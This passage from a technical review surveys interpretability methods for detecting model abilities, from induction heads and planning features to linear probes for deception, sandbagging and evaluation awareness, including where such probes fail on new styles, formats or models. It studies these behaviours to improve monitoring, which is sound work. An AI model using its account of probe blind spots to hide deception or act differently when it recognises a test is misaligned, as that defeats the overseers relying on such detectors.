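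One-layer models never formed induction heads, because the usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers, and they hardly improved at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context, which is strong causal evidence. The researchers had no such test for their large models and only about 15 snapshots over training, and they call that evidence correlational.

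### Heads that learn from examples

In-context learning often refers specifically to a model's ability to do a new case of a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, rather than to better prediction of later tokens in general. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. The test for function-vector heads also measures what a head does. The researchers shuffled the answers in ten worked examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly matched examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

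Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. But the scores are correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads. Earlier experiments that removed induction heads therefore probably also removed some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

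A high induction score is good evidence that a model can continue repeated text, but much weaker evidence about how well it learns from examples. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared later, at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. A developer tracking only those heads' induction scores would have seen them fall while the model got better at learning from examples.

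Cut-offs can also fail to transfer, even when the test does. Llama 2, the largest of the 12 models, had very low function-vector scores, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest may come from its architecture. Yet when they added its function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, the model recovered most of its normal accuracy. A developer who had set the cut-off on Pythia models might have wrongly concluded that Llama 2 lacked the mechanism.

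### Modular addition

A functional measure can be more precise when researchers understand the whole mechanism. In the standard example, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all others. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose quickly, a pattern known as grokking.

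The researchers worked out how the finished network does the sum. It represents each number as an angle, or more exactly as the sines and cosines of a few multiples of that angle, and combines them to get the angle for the sum. It then scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs and $k$ runs over a handful of frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right remainder. For a wrong answer the cosines differ from one another and partly cancel.

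This let the researchers compute two measures at every stage of training. For restricted loss, they kept only the part of the output at those frequencies and measured the error, which shows how well the trigonometric method works alone. For excluded loss, they removed only that part and measured the error on the training examples, which shows how well the network can do by memorising. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss began to rise while accuracy on new examples was still poor, so the network was already building the general method.

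A developer would like the same early reading for a dangerous capability. But the researchers took the frequencies from the finished network, and networks trained from different random starts learn different ones. For this task, a developer could try all 56 possible frequencies, but only because we know the network does addition with sines and cosines. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model finds a flaw in a web server.

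### Two criteria for planning

Work on planning has come closest to a functional test for a more complex process. A language model writes one token at a time, but it might choose a later word in advance and shape the words before it to fit. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

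*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) turns this into two criteria that anyone can apply to a model with sparse autoencoders.

- **Future-token encoding.** A feature is active at an early position, and its direction promotes a token that the model will write later. To check this, the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and see whether the later token is among the top results.
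- **Precursor influence.** The researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction at the early position and let the model write the text again. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and the planned token has to change, and the planned token has to disappear from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If a feature encodes the later token but has an effect only immediately before that token, the model is improvising. The researchers give no verdict if the intervention produces nonsense or if the planned token already appears in the prompt, since the model may simply be attending to it there.

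Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position of a 100-token text would take about 40 million interventions. Nainani and colleagues therefore first look for a smaller set of features that accounts for most of the model's next prediction. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position. They group the combinations that promote the same later token, test each group together, and then search backwards for the earliest position with an effect.

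In one of their cases, a programming task, the model has to sort a list of school subjects by their marks, and its solution includes the code `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the `1` means the list is sorted by the second item in each pair, which is the mark. A feature that promotes `1` is active at the word `sorted`, 11 tokens before the model writes the digit. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the function ended there. The `1` never appeared, and the program failed its test. The comma makes sense only if a sorting rule follows, so the model plausibly wrote it in anticipation of the rule.

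Another of the paper's cases is less convincing. The model is asked to find the *n*th tetrahedral number and uses the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. According to the paper, it is already planning the 2 in this formula at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes directly after "Write a function to", before the prompt has said what to find. A transformer's activation at one token can't depend on later tokens, so the model can't have been planning this formula at that point. Suppressing the supposed planning feature did make the model switch to a wrong method, which satisfies both criteria. A feature can evidently meet the criteria by helping to produce a later token without being a plan for it.

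### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues applied their method to 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They classified the model as planning on 13 tasks and improvising on 11, and did not classify it as either on the other 36. They found no clear rule for which tasks lead the model to plan.

The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct 2 and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it gave the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore have improved the choice between plans more than the ability to plan. The sample is small, though, and the planned tasks may have been harder.

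Gemma-2-2B also completed the couplet about the carrot, with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write that word. Some responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab". Gemma seems to have found the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had selected its rhyme in advance.

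Both models can rhyme, and the test distinguishes how they do it, at least on this one couplet. A developer who treated planning features as the signature of rhyming would wrongly conclude that Gemma-2-2B can't rhyme.

### Planning features in models that fail

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use similar criteria and explain why a probe isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need a plan, yet a probe could predict many of its future tokens. They therefore require an internal representation that causes the model to write both the later word and a context that suits it.

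Their simplest task has a one-word context. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", the more common article. The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

The 4B and 8B models already had features for words like "accountant". When the researchers multiplied those features' activity by five on examples the models had got wrong, the models became much more likely to write "an". Boosting random features didn't help. This is close to what a developer wants from an internal signature, since part of the mechanism was present in models that often failed the test. But the researchers identified the features by the word they promote, so this method requires knowing the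 right answers beforehand, as fine-tuning does.

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the 8B and 14B models, but the new second line didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old one did. When the researchers removed the last word and stopped steering, the models usually went back to the original rhyme.

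In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They steered the models toward a new rhyme using the mean difference between activations at the ends of lines with one rhyme and those with another. To test whether the rest of the second line had changed to suit the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model supply a new ending. It produced the target rhyme more often than chance. They call this kind of planning universal in language models.

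The results disagree partly because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, which pulled the model back towards the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed it, so they could detect even a slight change in the rest of the line. They also required only that the rate be above chance, which a model can achieve by preparing somewhat for the rhyme without planning the line around it. The same Qwen3 model can therefore pass one functional test for planning and fail another.

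### Where a rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared a probe with a causal test in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They looked at the line break after the first line of a couplet, which is a natural place for a model to store its rhyme if it chooses one before starting the second line.

For the probes, they gave each model the first lines of 1,200 couplets and had it write the second lines. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activation at one position, and tested them on the other 200. The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

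To check whether future words are easy to predict in any text, they also trained probes on 1,200 ordinary passages. Those probes got worse with each step ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than a word-frequency baseline. The couplet probes did far better at a similar distance, so the signal depends on the demands of the task. The control doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because the activation at the line break may contain the rhyme simply from attending to the preceding word.

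The strength of the signal varied with model size and family. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probe was at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), which used probes for the structure and content of a coming answer, also found that larger models did better within a family but not across families. A probe's accuracy in one family is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

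For the causal test, Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on both and copied the activation at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the model was using information from that position. The table shows how often this happened when they copied the activations from all layers at once.

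| Model | Copying at the last word | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Copying at the last word worked in most models, but that isn't evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also has to look back at the last word when it needs a rhyme. Only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the line break. In that model, the last word lost its influence at around layer 30, just as the line break gained influence. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 were mainly responsible for moving the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

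In Llama-3 70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, yet changing those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme. A developer relying on the probe would have reported a plan that the model doesn't seem to use. The causal results come from only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain. Maar and colleagues also found Gemma-3 27B to be an exception when they steered at the line break, along with Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

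How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a graph. They compressed the activations into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes for the prompt carried about the codes for later tokens. In the grammar task, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the path-finding task it stayed high, and on short paths the prompt codes carried more information about the second intermediate node than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. The method measures only statistical dependence, so it can't show that the models used this information to plan.

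### What a functional definition gains and costs

The main advantage of functional signatures is that researchers don't have to translate between activation spaces. Yin and Steinhardt computed the same induction score in models with 48 attention heads and models with more than 1,000. Ma and Rui copied activations between two runs of the same model, so the coordinates already matched, and they didn't need a direction from another model or any additional training. A functional test is also easier to interpret. If a head scores 0.8 on prefix matching, a developer knows what it does with repeated text, whereas a probe's score could come from anything that varied with the labels.

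Defining a signature this way requires understanding the mechanism first. Researchers knew what to look for in induction heads because they had already reverse-engineered very small transformers, and which measures to use for modular addition because they had worked out the whole algorithm. Rhyming is similarly convenient because the position and sound of the planned word are known in advance. Nainani and colleagues' method relies on the model's finished text to decide which future tokens to look for, although they think it could be extended to work while the model is still writing.

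The induction score uses attention weights, so it can't be used on an architecture without attention. The planning criteria need sparse autoencoders or similar tools for many layers, and Nainani and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B mainly because these already existed for it. Hanna and Ameisen stayed within the Qwen3 family because comparable models lacked such tools. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, their experiments take about a day on one large graphics processor and 3 terabytes of disk space. Copying activations requires far fewer computing resources, but the researcher has to know which positions to test and would miss a plan stored elsewhere.

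Finally, each task needs its own analysis. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for completing couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme to later words but contribute little when the model answers questions. Behavioural tests also suggest that planning isn't one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates operational reasoning, which improves with model size, from the ability to search through many combinations, which barely improves. A model's ability to plan rhymes is therefore little evidence that it can plan an attack on a computer network.

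## Whether the detector reads the ability or something that goes with it

Researchers understand few capabilities well enough to define a functional test for them. For the rest, they have to fit a detector to labelled examples, and it may learn a shortcut, meaning some feature that goes with the ability, instead of the ability itself. To find such shortcuts, researchers compare the detector with controls on its original data and then try it on data with a different format, topic or style. Almost all published checks of this kind concern deception, hallucination or a model's recognition that it is being tested, rather than abilities such as hacking. Researchers fit capability detectors in the same way, so these would be vulnerable to the same shortcuts.

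### What the controls rule out

The simplest text-only baseline uses only word counts from the input. If the probe beats it, vocabulary alone can't explain the probe's score, but the probe may still be relying on something else in the text. A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough text classifier could in principle match the probe's predictions. A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is, so researchers should also try a classifier that captures meaning.

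For a shuffled-label test, researchers assign the labels at random, train the probe again and score it on new examples. They need new examples because, when an activation contains more numbers than there are training examples, as in Di Cicco's study of correct code, a linear probe can nearly always separate those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. On new examples, the shuffled probe should have an AUROC close to 0.5. A higher score usually means that the researchers used the test examples to pick the best of many probes. For example, with 200 positives and 200 negatives, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If researchers fit a probe at each of 80 layers and reported only the best result, 80 independent useless probes would give an average of about 0.57. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words, so this test can't show whether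 the original probe relied on the wording.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) repeat Hewitt and Liang's 2019 warning that a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for this. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns or verbs. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "bread" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. The model shouldn't represent these arbitrary labels, so the probe can only predict them by memorising each word's label. If the probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the arbitrary ones, memorisation could explain its success, but if it scores only 60% on the arbitrary ones, the activations probably make the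 real labels easy to read.

A probe can pass all of these tests and still be reading a topic or an instruction.

### Probes that read the evidence in the text

Many datasets include text that explicitly states what the model is doing, such as a system prompt telling the model to underperform or reasoning in which the model writes that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how much probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) depend on such text. When the researchers removed the tokens that revealed the behaviour, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

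The researchers also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these, probes for bias scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. Probes for sandbagging scored 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.89. This comparison is less clean than deleting tokens, because the training may have changed more than what the models write. But the probes did worse under both methods, and developers most need to catch the models that don't put the behaviour into words.

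Tan and colleagues found a direction that marks a locked ability, but they fitted it on the locked models themselves, with the lock both on and off, which a developer can't do without knowing the password.

The text can also mislead researchers even when a probe easily beats a text-only baseline. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) collected answers to 1,000 factual questions from four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used one system prompt to request honest answers and another to request deliberately false ones. Linear probes on the last token of the answer reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every size, while a word-frequency baseline scored about 0.48 to 0.56.

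This is weaker evidence that the probes detect deception than it looks. The baseline presumably saw only the answers, since a classifier given the system prompt would have separated the two conditions easily, whereas the activation at the end of the answer can carry information from the system prompt. Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer anyway. The probes detected these as well as they did successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. They were therefore detecting that the model had been told to lie, or perhaps that it intended to, and not whether it had lied.

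### Which ability a query needs

Probes can still detect more than vocabulary. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether a model's activations show what a query requires before the model begins to answer. They labelled each query by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether carrying it out would change something, as a booking does. Asking which club Cristiano Ronaldo currently plays for, for example, needs outside information but no processing, and answering changes nothing.

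Linear probes were trained on 1,600 queries in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 920 new queries, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The best text-only baseline reached 86.0%, so most of the labels for ordinary queries can be predicted from their wording.

Choo and colleagues ran a harder test with 220 misleadingly worded queries. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check a live inventory, but the query already contains the answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the first three columns covers the queries that are misleading about the property in its heading, and the last covers all 220.

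| Method | Outside information | Processing | Changing something | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.0% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 64.9% | 44.3% | 76.7% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8% | 55.7% | 75.3% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% | 60.5% |

The probe beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property, and the best baseline for each property by 8 to 18 points. So the activations give the probe information that these baselines can't find in the words. The misleading wording also hurt the probe, which had got all three labels right on 94% of ordinary queries. Its best result may also be partly due to the labelling rules, which use a query's explicit verbs to decide whether it changes something. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user intends to book.

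These probes detect which ability a query needs, not whether the model has it. A probe on Llama's activations can correctly mark a question about a footballer's current club as needing outside information, even when Llama has no search tool to look it up. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use what the probes detect when they choose or operate tools.

When the researchers asked the models to classify the 920 queries in words, the models got all three labels right only 54% to 69% of the time. Better prompting or training might close the gap between these answers and the probes' results, since the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the prompts contained four. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the models encode more than they can express.

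### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers often judge whether a sparse autoencoder feature means anything by having a language model describe it from texts that activate it, then checking how well the description predicts where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies of them with random weights.

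A network with random weights can't write a sentence, let alone an exploit, but in many settings the descriptions of its features predicted their activity about as well as descriptions of the trained model's features did. The difference was larger in the smallest models than in the larger ones. As a check, the researchers replaced the trained model's input with random noise, so that the same word no longer had the same representation each time. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

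The likely explanation is that a random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern, and an autoencoder can find those patterns. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests that they represent something more abstract. The usual interpretability scores do not capture this difference.

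A feature labeled "software exploits" might therefore respond only to the word "exploit", and even a network with no abilities could have such a feature. Copies of the model with random weights would also make a good control for probes, because a probe that works equally well on one can't be detecting anything the model learned.

### Hallucination detectors and the type of task

Controls only catch the shortcuts that researchers think to test for, but trying a detector on a different dataset can expose others. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, where hallucination means claims that the source document doesn't support. Hallucination is a property of an answer, not a capability, but the shortcut they found could easily affect a capability detector.

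Many of these detectors were tested on RAGTruth, a dataset with three kinds of task: answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into text. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text answers from Llama-2 7B, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internals, scored 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version. Within individual tasks, the weaker version scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

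The data-to-text prompts in RAGTruth contain JSON data, and a linear probe on the model's activations could identify these prompts perfectly. Any detector trained or tuned on the whole dataset could therefore have learned to respond to the format. When the researchers moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Simple linear probes did no better than the more complicated methods.

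The same thing could happen with hacking tasks. Suppose that half of them involve websites and half involve compiled programs, and that the model solves 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A detector that recognises only the kind of task would reach an AUROC of 0.85, but it would fail on a new set of only website tasks. To catch this, researchers should report results separately for each kind of task, as RAGTruth did.

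Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that "hallucination" is also too broad a target. They suggest looking for narrower, better-defined faults, and for mechanisms such as the one that detects whether the model can recall facts about a given person or place.

### Deception probes in new styles and situations

Kumar tested the Gemma 3 probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. The average AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.65 in the 1B model, 0.76 in the 4B, 0.61 in the 12B and 0.49 in the 27B. Kumar's explanation is that the larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probes had relied on.

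The collapse in the 27B model, however, depends heavily on the layer. The average of 0.49 comes from layer 27. At layer 34, which Kumar used in a later experiment, a probe trained on the same plain answers averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles. Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four from 0.92 to 0.98. More varied training data therefore helped, but by much less than the difference between 0.49 and 0.98.

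The probes had more trouble with different kinds of deception. In the 27B model, Kumar tested the probe for deliberately false answers on cases where the model's answer contradicted its own belief. The probe's AUROC was 0.15, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing the scores would have given 0.85, so the activations did contain information that separates the two classes. But a developer without labelled examples of the new kind couldn't know to reverse them. The same transfer gave 0.75 in the 12B model, which shows that the correct sign can differ even between models in the same family.

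In the 4B model, a probe trained on role-played deception detected the other two kinds of deception with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85. In the 27B model, these fell to 0.77 and 0.22. Training the probes at the layer that suited the new data didn't improve transfer on average. "Deception" may therefore refer to several internal patterns, or the probes may have learned features peculiar to each dataset.

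### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether such probes fail because the activations lack the necessary information or because the probe relies on the wrong part of it. They trained deception probes on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two insider trading datasets, where the AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.87, and one sandbagging dataset, where the AUROC was 0.61.

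They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first component has the greatest variance, the next has the greatest variance that remains, and so on. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components of the role-play data. If $z_i$ is an activation's position along component $i$, a probe restricted to a set $S$ of components computes

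$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i z_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ still come from the role-play data. Only the choice of $S$ changes.

A made-up example with two components shows why leaving some out can help. Suppose the two components vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1. In the role-play data, deceptive answers are on average 3 higher on the first component, which reflects dramatic language, and 1 higher on the second, which reflects saying something false. The best linear probe has weights (3, 1) and an AUROC of 0.99. In the new data, deceptive answers are slightly less dramatic than honest ones, so they average 0.5 lower on the first component but still 1 higher on the second. The same probe scores 0.46 on this data. A probe that uses only the second component scores 0.76 on both datasets, but researchers who looked only at the role-play data would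 have rejected it for the probe that scores 0.99 there.

Yoo and Skapars also trained probes directly on the new datasets, using the same 100 components. These probes reached 0.87 to 0.95, so those components contained the information needed. To see how well the role-play probe could do with the right components, they started with none and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. With 8 to 15 components on average, the score rose to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. A developer facing a new context wouldn't have those labels, so these scores are an upper bound.

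The researchers then tried to choose the components without using the new data.

1. For each component, they found the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest.
2. A language model described the difference between the two groups and rated, from 1 to 10, how likely it was to carry over to other situations.
3. No component got more than 6. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that got a 6 both times.
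4. They trained a probe on the role-play data using only those 19 components.

On the harder insider-trading set, the method raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound of 0.929. On sandbagging, it raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap to the upper bound of 0.832. On the other insider-trading set, the original probe already did so well that the comparison is uninformative.

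The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full probe. This is consistent with the idea that fitting gives the most weight to features peculiar to the training data. But the study covers one model and one training dataset, and the researchers didn't test whether the model uses the components they chose. An AUROC of 0.66 for sandbagging is also too low to be very useful. In a capability detector, a similar method might discard components that reflect the topic or format of the training tasks, but nobody seems to have tried this.

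### Probes for recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave better on a safety test than in ordinary use. Unlike deception, evaluation awareness is a capability. But the usual probes for it score individual prompts, so they detect whether a prompt looks like a test or, at best, whether the model has recognised it as one.

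Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they chose for further work reached an AUROC of 0.82 on questions about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment. Random directions scored 0.52, prompt length 0.58 and the number of special characters 0.60. The researchers had used the same questions to pick the best layer, but that alone couldn't produce such a high score. The probe also generalised to several benchmarks and collections of real user requests. It classified 94% of the prompts in a sandbagging dataset as tests.

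Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe sometimes misclassified users' maths questions as tests, which suggests that it was responding to format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying a prompt's source and format separately. A language model rewrote real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the casual test prompts were the first lines of dialogues from a test dataset. The table shows how many prompts of each kind two probes classified as tests.

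| Probe | Test questions in test format | Test prompts in casual format | User requests in casual format | User requests in test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained on ordinary test questions and ordinary user requests, and it evidently relied on their layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label.

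Devbunova concludes that the paired probe detects the context, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise ShareGPT, the collection that supplied all the user requests. The test prompts came from other datasets. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, yet the probe classified every such line as a test prompt. Neither probe classified any prompts from two well-known sets of harmful requests as tests, although researchers use both for safety testing.

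### Whether evaluation awareness is one ability

If evaluation awareness were a single ability, a model that did well on one measure should usually do well on others. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared six measures across 37 open models. In one test, the models had to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation. 24 of them did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.62, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.64 to 0.49.

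Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. Models that judged transcripts well were less likely to change their response to a harmful request when the researchers changed its framing, for example by calling the situation hypothetical. This correlation (−0.79) remained after the researchers accounted for model size. But skill at judging transcripts had almost no relation to performance on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or to how well a probe could separate tests from deployment (−0.11).

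These results make it hard to defend a single score for evaluation awareness, but they don't show that the measures are unrelated. Many models performed close to chance, so much of the difference between them may be noise, which would hide a real correlation. With about 35 models, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.33 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Also, not all of the measures are of ability. One measures how framing affects a model's safety behaviour, and another measures how easily a probe can separate two kinds of prompt.

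Probe scores were a poor guide to what a model can do. The highest score for a probe based on contrasting prompts, 0.86, came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although models this small were close to chance at judging transcripts. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues rewrote the test prompts, which lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original prompts still scored at least 0.98 on every version. They take this as evidence of a robust internal representation, but it also shows that a probe can keep working on prompts the model misjudges.

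Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probe scores with what models write. In six open models, the probes separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions did not. But the scores barely predicted whether a model would mention that it might be in a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the probes' strongest correlation was weaker than that of random directions. However, there was little to predict, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such mention.

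A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. To check whether a probe detects silent recognition, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests, and they cannot determine this from its answers or the source of the prompts.

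Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply those labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is in a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. With a system prompt that identified it as a model with this habit, it produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and on 14.8% of real conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the system prompt added that this was an evaluation. The sign therefore responds to the idea of a test, but when the prompt doesn't mention an evaluation, the model mainly recognises exam questions.

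The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They used ten linear probes, an improved variant of the logit lens, and a version of the base model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods was reliable. Four of the linear probes came from pairs of prompts that state the context directly, such as whether the model is talking to a user or an evaluator. These four may have failed because reading such a statement and inferring a test from the style of a question involve different computations, which would be another case of one name covering two abilities. The researchers also built every detector on the base model, and the training that produced the model organism may have changed the signal the detectors were meant to find.

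## Reusing a detector on a model trained from the same base

A successor, which is a model made by further training a base model, should be the easiest kind of model to transfer a detector to, although Donnelly and colleagues' detectors failed on one. Further training starts from the base model's weights, so the 700th number in the successor's activations has the same meaning as in the base model at first, and training shifts that meaning gradually. A developer can therefore apply the base model's probe directly to the successor's activations at the same layer.

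The score's reliability depends on how much the training changed the model. Two studies of abilities give some reason for optimism. Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on simple synthetic tasks and found that this mostly added a thin layer on top of capabilities the models already had. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how a model keeps track of which object has which attribute. They found that the same components do this in the base model and its fine-tuned version, but more strongly in the fine-tuned one. A probe can still fail when the components survive, because the activations can move far enough to end up on the wrong side of its boundary.

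### A probe for harmful requests in four model families

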